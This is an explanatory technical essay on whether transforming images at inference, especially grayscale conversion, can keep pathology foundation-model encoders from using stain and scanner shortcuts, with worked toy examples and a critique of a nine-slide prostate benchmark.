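# Can changing the image at inference remove shortcuts a vision model learned in pretraining? A comparison with changing the training

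## Pretrained image encoders, shortcuts and where a transformation can be applied

A pretrained image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. A smaller model then uses those numbers to answer a question about the picture, such as whether a piece of tissue contains cancer. Encoders also tend to record nuisance features, which are properties of the image that are irrelevant to the question, such as which hospital stained the tissue or which scanner digitized it. When a nuisance feature is correlated with the answer in the training data, the smaller model can take a shortcut by predicting the answer from the nuisance feature. It then makes mistakes on images where that correlation doesn't hold.

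Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) tested seven pathology encoders on prostate biopsies in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* and concluded that "augmentation applied during inference cannot undo shortcuts learned during pre-training". Inference-time augmentation means any change to the images when someone uses the model, with the encoder's weights left as they are. Among other things, Ebbert and Della Corte removed all color from the images, and they could still tell from the encoders' output which slide most of the images came from. They wrote that the more robust encoders likely owed their results to choices made in training, such as diverse data sources, random variation of the stain colors, and the architecture. They did not test this explanation, and their encoders mostly differ in several of these respects at once.

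Editing an image at inference does not change the encoder's weights, so it cannot remove a shortcut the encoder has learned. The useful question is whether editing can keep a nuisance feature from affecting the prediction, even though the encoder would still respond to that feature if it were present. This matters in practice because a laboratory that downloads an encoder can easily recolor its own images but cannot repeat the pretraining of a model like Virchow2, which used 3.1 million slides.

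### From a slide to a prediction

A pathology laboratory cuts a thin section of tissue and stains it, usually with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which color the cell nuclei purple and most of the rest pink. It then scans the section, and the resulting image is called a slide. Slides are far too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts them into small squares called patches. Ebbert and Della Corte's smaller patches measure 224 pixels on a side, or about a tenth of a millimeter of tissue at their magnification.

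The encoder turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that later steps use in place of the patch. Embeddings from the encoder Phikon have 768 numbers, and those from Virchow have 2,560. A classifier head, a small model trained on labeled embeddings, then predicts the patch's label. The head may be a single linear layer, called a linear probe, or a nearest-neighbor rule that takes a vote among the most similar labeled patches. To classify a whole slide, another model combines the embeddings of its patches.

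The encoder usually stays frozen throughout, meaning its weights don't change. Pathologists call these encoders foundation models, and *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* attributes their popularity to how well they transfer to new tasks with frozen features and few labels. A hospital with a few hundred annotated slides has enough data to train a head but not an encoder.

Self-supervised pretraining uses patches without labels. The training program makes altered views of each patch by cropping, flipping, blurring or shifting the colors, and adjusts the encoder's weights until the views give matching embeddings. Another part of the method keeps the network from giving every image the same embedding. Most recent pathology encoders use methods of this kind called DINOv2 and DINOv3, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues,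 2026). Anything two views have in common can help to match them. If the alterations leave the fine grain of a scanner intact, that grain helps, and the encoder comes to record it along with the tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method that blocks this shortcut. The network must find a patch's counterpart, taken under a different scanner or stain, among candidates that all share one scanner and one stain, so recognizing the scanner doesn't help it pick the right candidate.

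### Present, encoded, used

A nuisance feature can be present in the image, encoded in the embedding, or used by the head. Papers often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another.

Differences in staining, scanning and processing give each center's slides a center signature, which can be visible in the images. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) shows sample images from Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from Dutch hospitals, in which the patches from Utrecht are more purple than those from Nijmegen.

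A feature is encoded if someone can recover it from the embedding alone. For each of 20 pathology encoders, Grisi and colleagues predicted which of two Camelyon centers a patch came from by a vote among its nearest neighbors. The vote was right 91 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Whether a head uses the center depends on its training data. If one hospital contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, the center signature predicts the diagnosis, and a head that uses it will look accurate until it is tested on images from a third hospital. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a very large public collection of slides, is confounded in this way because each of its source codes stands for one institution paired with one cancer type, so the code identifies the cancer type. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement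 in Medical Imaging* (2026) gives hospital-specific markers and differences in image resolution as examples from radiology. A feature is a shortcut in the strict sense only if the head uses it because of such an accident of the training data.

The distinction matters because encoding and use don't always go together. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained linear heads on frozen embeddings to detect findings such as fluid around the lungs. They then subtracted from the embeddings whatever a linear model could predict from a given patient characteristic, retrained the heads, and measured the drop in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sex was the easiest characteristic to read from the embeddings, at 0.942, yet subtracting it lowered the heads' AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder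 to read, at 0.774, but subtracting it lowered their AUROC by 0.018. The subtraction removes only linear traces (a small neural network could still recover sex afterwards), so the result applies only to linear heads.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied the training data while holding the encoding of age roughly constant. They trained whole networks to find fluid in chest X-rays and selected those from which a probe could estimate the patient's age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years on average. Performance differed by about 47 percent per decade of age when age and disease were correlated in the training data, but by 1.6 percent when the data were balanced by age. Networks that encode about the same amount of age information can therefore differ greatly in how much harm it does. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected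 characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) also see an open problem in how to establish that a model uses the information it encodes.

There is still reason to worry about encoding. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) argue that the embedding directions that encode the medical center probably overlap with those that encode biology, partly because hospitals treat different patients. If so, nobody can cleanly remove the center afterwards. They also examined the errors of a nearest-neighbor head that classified cancer types. With five centers, a fifth of the misleading neighbors should have come from the same center as the misclassified patch by chance. For the encoder Phikon-v2, the share among the closest ones was above 95 percent. This is good evidence that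 the head used the center, but a nearest-neighbor head has to weigh every dimension of the embedding, whereas a linear head can give a dimension little weight. Logistic regression, a linear method, did tend to fail on the same patches, though some patches may simply be hard for any head.

This bears on Ebbert and Della Corte's claim. Being able to identify the slide after removing the color shows that slide identity is still encoded, but that alone doesn't show that a head trained to grade cancer uses it.

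### Where one can intervene

Between the slide and the prediction there are six places to act.

- (a) Change the test images only. The encoder and the head stay exactly as they were.
- (b) Change all images before they reach the frozen encoder, and train the head on embeddings of the changed images.
- (c) Run several changed copies of each image through the model and average the outputs, which is test-time averaging.
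- (d) Change the embeddings or the head, for example by correcting the embeddings with each center's statistics, or by penalizing the head during training for carrying information about the center.
- (e) Change the encoder's weights by fine-tuning, a short further round of training.
- (f) Change the pretraining itself: its augmentation, its objective or the sources of its data.

Inference-time augmentation covers (a), (b) and (c). It is easy to confuse (a) with (b), but their results can differ greatly. Under (a), the head receives embeddings unlike any in its training data, so a fall in accuracy may be due to that mismatch and unrelated to the nuisance feature. Under (b), the head can adapt during training, though the encoder may still receive images unlike those in its pretraining. However, (b) requires the labeled training images and retraining the head, so it takes more preparation than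 the word "inference" suggests.

The points also differ in what they require. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* notes that adversarial training of the head generally requires knowing which site each image came from, and that corrections to embeddings may need statistics from a new hospital before they work there. It also criticizes recoloring methods because they do not explicitly deal with a scanner's optics, resolution or compression, and may remove color that matters for the diagnosis. Filiot and colleagues point out that changes to the image, the embedding or the head leave the encoder unchanged, and they argue for (e) instead. Ebbert and Della Corte's conclusion mainly compares inference-time changes with (f), so it leaves out much of the middle of the list.

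### How to measure a learned nuisance

To measure how strongly an encoder's embeddings capture an attribute, researchers freeze the encoder and train a new classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* does this for patients' age, race and sex. In pathology, the classifier usually predicts the medical center or the slide. Its accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing, which is 11 percent for nine slides. Accuracy also depends on the type of classifier. Using logistic regression, de Jong and colleagues identified which of five centers a patch came from with 93 to 99 percent accuracy for every foundation model they tested. Accuracy was lower with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which predicted the cancer type from Virchow2's embeddings better than it predicted the center.

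The accuracy gap measures how much less accurate a head is on new slides than on familiar ones. Ebbert and Della Corte train and test a head on different patches of the same slide, then train one on eight slides and test it on the ninth, and subtract the second accuracy from the first. For the encoder HistoEncoder, the gap is 79.6 minus 59.7, or 19.9 percentage points. A large gap suggests that the embeddings carry much information specific to a slide, but the gap also widens because tumors differ between patients for reasons unrelated to the stain and because slides differ in their mix of classes. Based on Ebbert and Della Corte's patch counts, always predicting the most common class in the training patches would score about 55 percent within slides and 46 percent across them, which is a gap of 9 points without using an encoder.

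The robustness index comes from PathoROB, a benchmark covering 34 medical centers, whose journal publication BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, announced in June 2026. For each patch, one finds its *k* nearest neighbors in embedding space, leaving out patches from the same slide. A neighbor that shares both class and center with the patch could be close for either reason, and one that shares neither could be close for some other reason, so the index ignores both kinds. It counts neighbors of the same class from other centers (SO) and neighbors of another class from the same center (OS), adds up each count over all patches, and takes

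RI = SO / (SO + OS).

If SO is 60 and OS is 20, the index is 60/80 = 0.75. A value of 1 means that all the informative neighbors match on biology, and 0 means that they all match on the center.

Comparing these values across encoders or datasets requires caution. Grisi and colleagues found that on Camelyon, with *k* at 11, only 10 to 46 percent of patches had any informative neighbor, depending on the encoder, so the encoders were scored on different patches. The neutral value, which is what randomly drawn neighbors would give, also depends on the dataset. It is 0.5 with two classes and two centers in equal numbers. PathoROB's esophagus set has six classes and three centers, so each patch has two groups of possible SO neighbors and five of OS, and the neutral value is about 0.29.

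De Jong and colleagues introduced an older index with the same name in January 2025. It is the number of same-class neighbors divided by the number of same-center neighbors, and it could range from 1/4 to 4 on their data. Virchow2 had the highest value, 1.2, which would be impossible on the newer scale. The older index also counts neighbors that match on both class and center, which the newer one leaves out. Adding 100 such neighbors to the example above gives a ratio of 160/120, or 1.33, and adding 1,000 gives 1,060/1,020, or 1.04. The newer index stays at 0.75 in both cases. Ebbert and Della Corte quote values from the older index.

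Measuring whether a classification head uses a shortcut requires an experiment on the head. PathoROB trains linear probes on a series of training sets in which class and center go from unrelated to perfectly aligned, while the total size and the share of each class and center stay fixed. The test set stays balanced, so any accuracy the probe loses on centers it was trained on, as the alignment increases, is attributed to the shortcut. Grisi and colleagues repeated this experiment and expressed the loss as a share of the probe's original accuracy above chance. They did so because, in a two-class task, a fall from 95 to 79 percent is about the same proportion of the original accuracy as a fall from 60 to 50 percent, but only the second leaves the probe at chance. Encoders with a higher robustness index lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across three datasets. The index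 is therefore a fair guide to which encoders are prone to shortcuts, though a particular head may still have learned none.

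## What transforming an image at inference can remove in principle

Let x be an image, T a transformation such as conversion to grayscale, and f the encoder. Transforming the image at inference changes the embedding that the classifier head receives from f(x) to f(T(x)). Since the encoder's weights stay fixed, whether a nuisance feature still affects the prediction depends on how much of it is left in T(x) and on what else the model has learned.

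### The data-processing inequality

Let S be the nuisance feature, for instance which of two equally common hospitals stained the tissue. The mutual information I(A; S) measures, in bits, how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about S. It is 0 if A tells nothing about the hospital and 1 if A settles the question. The encoder has no access to the hospital except through T(x), so the data-processing inequality holds:

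I(f(T(x)); S) ≤ I(T(x); S).

In words, the embedding of the transformed image cannot contain more information about the hospital than the transformed image does. If T deletes every trace of the hospital, the right side is 0, so the left side is also 0 and no encoder can recover the hospital, whatever its weights.

The inequality gives only an upper bound. If traces remain in T(x), the encoder may keep or lose them, and may also make them easier for a linear head to use. The inequality also applies to information about the diagnosis, so no encoder can recover any of it that T deletes.

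Removing every trace of the scanner is a demanding requirement. Moyer and Golland (2021), in *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome*, point out that every medical image comes from some scanner, so nobody has an example without scanner traces. They also show that removing all information about the site can reduce accuracy. Suppose one diagnosis occurs at only one hospital in the data. If a model predicts this diagnosis for exactly the right patients, each such prediction identifies the hospital. A model whose output is independent of the hospital therefore has to miss some of these patients or give the diagnosis to others who don't have it.

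Deleting a feature before it enters the network has an advantage over deleting it later. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran image classifiers on a photograph and on a copy without some visual cue, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer, they copied the values at the cue's location from the second run into the first and measured how much of the score difference between the two runs this reproduced. For example, if the cue raises a score from 5 to 8, a swap that lowers it to 5.3 reproduces 90 percent of the effect. Swaps in early layers reproduced most of the effect. By the later layers, the cue's influence had spread to other locations, and swaps at the original location did little. Other corrections to the later layers might still work, but they would require locating that influence.

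### Three classifiers that look the same

In the following example, T deletes one carrier of the nuisance feature and may leave another. Each patch has three features that take the value +1 or −1: morphology m (the shape and arrangement of the cells), color c and texture t. The class is +1 for malignant and −1 for benign, and both are equally common. Morphology matches the class 80 percent of the time. The hospital determines both color and texture, so they always agree. They match the class 95 percent of the time in training but only 5 percent in deployment, perhaps because the hospital that used to send mostly malignant cases now sends mostly benign ones. Within each class, morphology is independent of color and texture.

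The classifier computes a score and predicts malignant if the score is positive, benign if it is negative, and either one at random if it is 0. Converting the image to grayscale sets c to 0.

If a model's score is m + 2c, where m is morphology and c is color, the color term is always larger than the morphology term. The prediction therefore always matches the color, and accuracy is 95 percent in training and 5 percent in deployment. Converting the images to grayscale leaves the weight of 2 on color unchanged but sets c to zero, so the score is just m and deployment accuracy rises to 80 percent.

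If the score is 2c, the model has learned only color. In grayscale every score is 0, so the classifier guesses, and deployment accuracy rises only to 50 percent. If the score is m + 2c + 2t, the grayscale score is m + 2t, which always has the same sign as t, so deployment accuracy stays at 5 percent.

| Score | Training hospitals, color | Training hospitals, grayscale | Deployment, color | Deployment, grayscale |
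|---|---|---|---|---|
| m + 2c | 95% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| 2c | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| m + 2c + 2t | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |

The three classifiers make the same prediction for every patch in color, so accuracy on unedited images can't distinguish them. Testing the grayscale conversion only on images from the training hospitals would also be misleading, because accuracy falls from 95 to 80 percent for the classifier that the conversion repairs and doesn't change for the one it fails to help.

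The same example shows that a probe can predict the hospital better than chance even when a transformation has left no trace of the stain. Color alone gives 1 bit about the hospital, and so does texture alone, so converting to grayscale removes no information about it. Deleting both still leaves 0.22 bits in the training data, because morphology and hospital are each correlated with the class, and morphology therefore matches the hospital's color 77 percent of the time. This remaining information comes from the mix of diagnoses at each hospital, and it disappears if each hospital contributes the two classes equally.

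### Colored digits

The best-known test of this kind with a real network is in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues. They labeled handwritten digits by whether the digit was below 5, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that accuracy from shape alone could not exceed 75 percent. They colored each digit red or green. The color matched the label 80 percent of the time in one training set, 90 percent in another and 10 percent in the test set.

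An ordinarily trained network reached 87.4 percent in training and 17.1 percent in the test. A rule that used only color would have scored 10 percent in the test, so the network relied mostly or entirely on color. A network that received grayscale images scored 73.0 percent, close to the ceiling. The method the paper introduced, which favors features that relate to the label in the same way in both training sets, scored 66.9 percent on color images. It used the difference between the two training sets to detect that color was unreliable, whereas the grayscale network depended on someone knowing this beforehand.

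Arjovsky and colleagues trained the grayscale network, which scored 73.0 percent, on grayscale images from the start. Its score shows that the images contain enough information without color to reach that accuracy. It does not show whether converting only the test images to grayscale would substantially improve the network that scored 17.1 percent, which depends on how much that network had learned about shape.

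Whether removing color helps also depends on the task. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of the experiment in which color is the reliable feature and the digit is the shortcut. Converting those images to grayscale would remove the feature the model should use and leave the shortcut in place.

### When the network never learned the harder feature

The classifier with the score 2c has a close counterpart in experiments from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to produce simple rules where more complex ones would also fit the data. The researchers made each image by joining a handwritten digit and a small photograph. Zeros always went with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart.

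Four standard architectures reached 100 percent accuracy on these images. The researchers then shuffled one half at a time across the test images, which broke its link to the class. Shuffling the photographs barely changed accuracy, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. The photographs were still learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4 percent when trained on them alone.

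The result was more extreme on synthetic data, where a simple feature predicted the class 95 percent of the time and each of several complex features predicted it perfectly. Networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95 percent. When the researchers removed it before training, networks learned the complex features and scored 100 percent. When they instead scrambled it after training, accuracy fell to 50 percent.

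The three-feature example suggests one reason. Training usually rewards a network for assigning high probability to the right class, and that reward can be measured in bits. Learning morphology saves 0.28 bits per image when color and texture are absent, but only 0.06 more when color is present and already learned. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to describe the data given that rule. By that accounting, a complex feature becomes worth learning once the training set is large enough, and the presence of color makes the training set needed to learn morphology about five times as large. Marty and colleagues find that more data rules out trivial shortcuts in some regimes, while in others less data is better because it keeps the network from learning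 complex but unreliable cues.

Recent work suggests that the 2020 result is less universal than it looked. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) repeated a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph test. A network with the usual activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) scored no better than chance on the photographs, but learned activation functions could steer training toward either half. Self-supervised encoders, which are closer to the ones pathologists use, can learn part of the harder feature. In *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*, Farndale, Henderson and colleagues (2025) trained one on the two-class images, then tested how well a classifier using its output could identify the photographs. The classifier reached 64 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for an encoder trained on photographs alone and 50 percent for guessing.

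Farndale and colleagues found a similar gap in tissue. On images in which each channel shows one protein, standard self-supervised encoders gave only 55 to 57 percent accuracy at distinguishing T cell subtypes. With a pretraining method that forces the encoder to record something from every channel, accuracy was 81 to 85 percent. The standard encoders did nearly as well as those trained with this method at distinguishing broad cell types, so testing only those types would have missed the problem. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports results in line with those of Shah and colleagues on texture datasets, including one of colorectal tissue. Pathology encoders train on far more varied images than any of these experiments used, so they are unlikely to have failed to learn morphology completely. They could quite plausibly have missed some subtle part of it,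 and changing the test image cannot supply what the encoder never learned to record.

### When another carrier survives

Even with the red and green digits, an ordinary grayscale conversion would leave the shortcut in place, because the two colors would still differ in brightness. The usual formula is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, so a pure green digit comes out almost twice as bright as a pure red one. Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this by making grayscale images that were the same for both colors.

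In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained some networks on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, and others on grayscale versions of the same photographs. The grayscale networks did better than those trained on the originals but were still biased, as one would expect, since a bright dog is still bright in grayscale.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives how much a remaining shortcut matters in a linear model whose shortcuts are independent of one another within each class. Logistic regression then weights a feature that is right with probability p by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 1.39 for a feature that is right 80 percent of the time and 2.94 for one that is right 95 percent of the time, so the weight of 2 on color in the example is about what training would produce. Removing some of the shortcuts is enough only if the real feature's weight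 exceeds the total weight of the shortcuts that remain. Morphology would have to be right more than 95 percent of the time to outweigh one remaining 95 percent shortcut, and more than 99.7 percent of the time to outweigh two.

Color and texture always agree in the example, so training can divide the weight between them in any way without affecting accuracy on color images. The score m + 1.5c + 0.5t, for instance, gives the same predictions on these images as the other three. In grayscale it becomes m + 0.5t, so morphology determines the prediction and deployment accuracy is 80 percent. Whether grayscale works may therefore depend on how training happened to divide the weight, which ordinary accuracy figures don't show.

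Removing only one carrier can reduce accuracy. Suppose that at a new hospital color matches the class and texture contradicts it. With the score m + 2c + 2t, color and texture cancel, and morphology gives 80 percent accuracy. In grayscale, texture outweighs morphology and every prediction is wrong. Alavi observed a milder version of this in bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, but the edits were made to the training images, so the network could adapt to them. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group of pictures still rose from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, and it reached 98.2 percent when both shortcuts were randomized.

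A shortcut is also hard to detect when other features carry the same information. In the example, when the model's score is m + 2c + 2t, converting the images to grayscale changes no predictions, though color contributes 2 points to every score. In a harder experiment, Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight shortcuts, then randomized one shortcut at a time. In three of five training runs, a test that counted changed predictions detected none of the eight. A test that measured the change in the score detected all of them. An unchanged diagnosis after a transformation is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the feature, and it is better to check whether the score changed.

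### When the transformed image is unfamiliar

Even if T removes the nuisance feature completely and the encoder has learned morphology, accuracy can be low because T(x) is unlike any image in the encoder's training data. Suppose the encoder in the example registers morphology correctly in only 90 percent of grayscale patches. The accuracy of m + 2c in deployment is then 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 percent. If the encoder does no better than chance on grayscale patches, accuracy is 50 percent, the same as for a classifier that never learned morphology.

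How severe this is depends heavily on the network. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) tested 88 networks, most of them pretrained on color photographs, on grayscale images with a fifth of the original contrast. It describes these images as outside the networks' training domain. Twelve networks scored below 50 percent, many of them small or early ones, such as AlexNet, whose accuracy was already low. Accuracy changed very little for the other 76.

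*The Shape of Events* (2026) compared nine models on grayscale photographs. The best had learned to imitate a model that worked without color. One with adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images to make a network more stable, scored about 13 points below the baseline. Another, trained to rely more on shape, did no better than the baseline. Neither general robustness nor reliance on shape seems to guarantee that a network can do without color. The photographs all showed everyday objects, and results on stained tissue, which is nearly always purple and pink, could be more or less sensitive to the loss of color.

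### Retraining the head on transformed images

The discussion so far has assumed that the original head is kept, which is point (a) in the list of places to intervene. At point (b), a new head trained on transformed images can adapt to their unusual embeddings if those embeddings still distinguish the classes.

The new head can also use features that the old one did not, if the encoder represents them. Alavi tested how much this matters by retraining only the last layer of two networks on images with all the known shortcuts randomized. One network had been trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four shortcuts present. The other had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then trained on the birds. Accuracy on the worst group was 19.0 percent for cats and dogs, compared with 71.3 percent after retraining the whole network. For the birds it was 95.7 percent,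 compared with 98.2. The first network had never learned to represent the animals, so its new last layer had few useful features to use. Classifiers with the score 2c can therefore differ in whether the encoder represents morphology, even though they respond alike at point (a). If the encoder does represent it and the old head did not use it, retraining the head can raise accuracy from 50 to 80 percent.

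But a retrained head can learn the shortcut again. Farndale and colleagues warn that this can happen however good the pretraining was, because a head will use the simple features whenever they are more predictive. For example, grayscale conversion at point (a) raises the deployment accuracy of the classifier m + 1.5c + 0.5t to 80 percent. If a laboratory then trains a new head on grayscale images from the same confounded training set, color is absent but texture still matches the class 95 percent of the time. Logistic regression gives morphology a weight of 1.39 and texture a weight of 2.94, and deployment accuracy falls back to 5 percent.

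There are two ways to prevent this. If the transformation deletes every carrier, the confounding does no harm because the head has nothing to learn it from. This is why the grayscale network of Arjovsky and colleagues came so close to the ceiling even though color matched the label in most of its training images. If a carrier remains, the head needs training data in which texture and class are unrelated, and it then gives texture a weight of 0. The laboratory won't discover that it needs such data by testing on held-out images from the training hospitals, because the retrained head scores 95 percent on them and the old one scores 80.

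## Grayscale conversion tested on pathology encoders

Grayscale conversion replaces each pixel's color with a single brightness value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The standard formula weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114. On an H&E slide, purple nuclei become dark gray and the pink tissue around them light gray, so the shapes that pathologists use for grading remain visible. Part of the center signature also remains, because laboratories differ in stain strength as well as hue.

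### What a gray image keeps

A nucleus might be purple, with an RGB value of (150, 110, 180), and the tissue around it pink, with a value of (235, 170, 205). Doubling the amount of dye squares the fraction of light that passes through, by the Beer–Lambert law, so a layer that let through half the light now lets through a quarter.

| | Color | Brightness | Color with twice the dye | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
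| Purple nucleus | (150, 110, 180) | 130 | (88, 47, 127) | 68 |
| Pink tissue | (235, 170, 205) | 193 | (217, 113, 165) | 150 |

The heavier stain darkens both and raises the contrast between them from 63 to 82. An encoder that receives gray images can therefore still distinguish a laboratory that stains heavily from one that stains lightly. Grayscale conversion does remove hue. A redder purple, (180, 98, 163), also has a brightness of 130, so the two purples look the same in gray.

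In *Structure over color*, Dalton, Ellis and Rakha (2026) corrected slides that were too dark or too bright by rescaling only their brightness. The fault was therefore entirely in brightness, which grayscale keeps. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) measured stains in PLISM, a collection of the same tissues stained under many protocols and digitized on several scanners. The strength of both stains varied slightly more between scanners than between protocols, while the color difference between the two stains varied more between protocols. If that holds elsewhere, grayscale should hide the staining protocol better than the scanner.

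Grayscale conversion seems to reduce diagnostic accuracy very little. Dalton and colleagues trained separate networks to recognize high-grade nuclei in breast cancer, using 192 cases from three institutions, and tested them on 271 cases from other institutions. AUROC was 0.85 with color images and 0.86 with gray ones. It was 0.81 with brightness held constant and only hue left, so gray and hue-only images each retain much of the diagnostic information. However, grading nuclei depends heavily on shape, and accuracy could fall more on a task that depends on subtle color.

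### Nine prostate slides

Ebbert and Della Corte tested grayscale conversion on frozen encoders. They drew their benchmark from PANDA, a public collection of prostate biopsies. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by Gleason pattern, which describes how far the glands have lost their normal structure. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can determine whether a patient is monitored or treated. Nine of the 546 slides with detailed annotations met the benchmark's criteria, which included having more than 30 patches each of benign tissue, pattern 3 and pattern 4. They come from nine patients at one hospital, Radboud in the Netherlands, and provide 2,770 patches, half of them pattern 4.

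Every patch comes in eight versions: the original, grayscale, random color changes, random changes to the strength of each stain, Macenko stain normalization, added noise, rotations and flips, and all the changes in sequence. Ebbert and Della Corte computed embeddings of each version with seven encoders and classified each patch by a vote among its five nearest labeled neighbors. They did this first within slides, with 80 percent of each slide's patches labeled, and then across slides. The labeled patches seem to have been gray whenever the test patches were, so this tests point (b), changing all the images and fitting the head to the result.

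These are the results on the original color images:

| Encoder | Accuracy within slides | Accuracy across slides | Gap as printed | Slide identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 0.715 | 0.508 | 0.208 | 0.807 |
| Virchow2 | 0.718 | 0.472 | 0.202 | 0.810 |
| UNI | 0.767 | 0.519 | 0.249 | 0.846 |
| UNI2 | 0.715 | 0.476 | 0.240 | 0.850 |
| Phikon | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.269 | 0.846 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.722 | 0.472 | 0.250 | 0.850 |
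| HistoEncoder | 0.796 | 0.597 | 0.199 | 0.903 |

Guessing would identify the slide 11 percent of the time. Depending on the encoder, 55 to 64 percent of a patch's 50 nearest neighbors came from the same slide.

Grayscale lowered accuracy across slides for every encoder, by 0.5 to 4 percentage points. Random color changes lowered it by 0.5 to 3 points. With all the changes combined, accuracy ranged from 43.7 to 56.5 percent. These results don't suggest that removing color helped the head with new slides.

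Small drops are hard to interpret here because accuracy across slides was already low in full color. Virchow2, UNI2, Phikon and Phikon-v2 scored only about one point above the 46 percent that comes from always answering "pattern 4". They had little accuracy above that baseline to lose, so a small drop is weak evidence that they work well on gray images. The benchmark also contains 58 patches of pattern 5, all on one slide. When that slide is the test slide, the labeled patches include no examples of pattern 5, so the head must misclassify all 58. This can add up to 3 points to the average gap.

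HistoEncoder is the only one of the seven encoders trained specifically on prostate tissue, but its lead may also come from its larger patches, which were 512 pixels on a side while the others were 224. The larger patches cover five times the area, so they show more of each gland. Their labels are also cleaner, since the dominant pattern fills 89 percent of an average large patch and 83 percent of a small one.

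HistoEncoder's gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.21 across the eight conditions, whereas for five of the other encoders it varied by less than 0.06. A gap of 0.09 would be a success for inference-time augmentation if it came from better results on new slides, but it could equally come from worse results on familiar ones. If the 0.09 gap is from the combined condition, in which HistoEncoder scored 56.5 percent across slides, then its accuracy within slides fell from 79.6 to about 65.5 percent.

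Some of the printed results also contradict each other. For Virchow2, the printed gap is 0.202, but 0.718 minus 0.472 is 0.246. The gap is probably the mistake, because the abstract of the 2026 journal version, in which Ebbert and Della Corte corrected other statements about the Virchow models, still gives 47.2 percent across slides. With a gap of 0.246, Virchow2 drops from the second-smallest gap to the fourth-smallest. The preprint says in one place that the combined changes hurt every encoder and in another that UNI2 improved. It also puts the median accuracy per slide at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. For an encoder averaging 0.472 over nine slides, a median of 0.7 would mean that the four worst slides averaged 0.19 or less. These problems make the ranking of the encoders unreliable, but they don't affect the finding that the slide is easy to identify in color.

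It is less clear how easily slide identity can be predicted from grayscale images. Ebbert and Della Corte write that it stayed highly predictable, but they show the values only in a plot. Elsewhere they call anything above 70 percent high, so the values could have stayed the same or fallen by 10 to 20 points. Their dataset page provides the images, labels and slide identifiers for every condition, though no slide-identity results. Anyone could compute the values from these files, but the results might not match the plot because the page lists 3,872 images per condition and the paper lists 2,770.

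### Slide identity includes the patient

Even an exact figure would not show that the encoders had learned shortcuts. Each patient has only one slide, so identifying the slide also identifies the patient. Patients differ in the size of their nuclei, the amount of inflammation, the tissue between the glands and the cancer itself, and a good encoder should record these differences. The benchmark cannot separate them from differences in stain and processing.

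The diagnosis itself partly reveals which slide a patch came from, and that information can't be removed without removing the diagnosis too. For example, slide 3501 has more pattern 4 patches than any other slide, and slide 416 has all the pattern 5 patches. Based on the published patch counts, someone who knew only a patch's Gleason pattern and always guessed the slide with the most patches of that pattern would be right 22 percent of the time, twice the rate for blind guessing.

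The accuracy gap has a similar problem. Ebbert and Della Corte split each slide's patches at random, which can put two neighboring patches of the same gland on opposite sides of the split. The head then finds a close match within the slide for reasons unrelated to staining. A cleaner test would compare several slides from one patient, stained on different days, or one slide scanned on two machines. Any difference an encoder detected would then come mostly from the preparation or the scanner.

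Grayscale had little chance to help in this setting. All nine slides come from the same hospital, so there were no differences between hospitals to remove, and color had not been deliberately correlated with the diagnosis. Converting the images to grayscale before passing them to seven frozen encoders did not improve grading on new patients from that hospital. This negative result is useful, but it is much narrower than the claim Ebbert and Della Corte drew from it.

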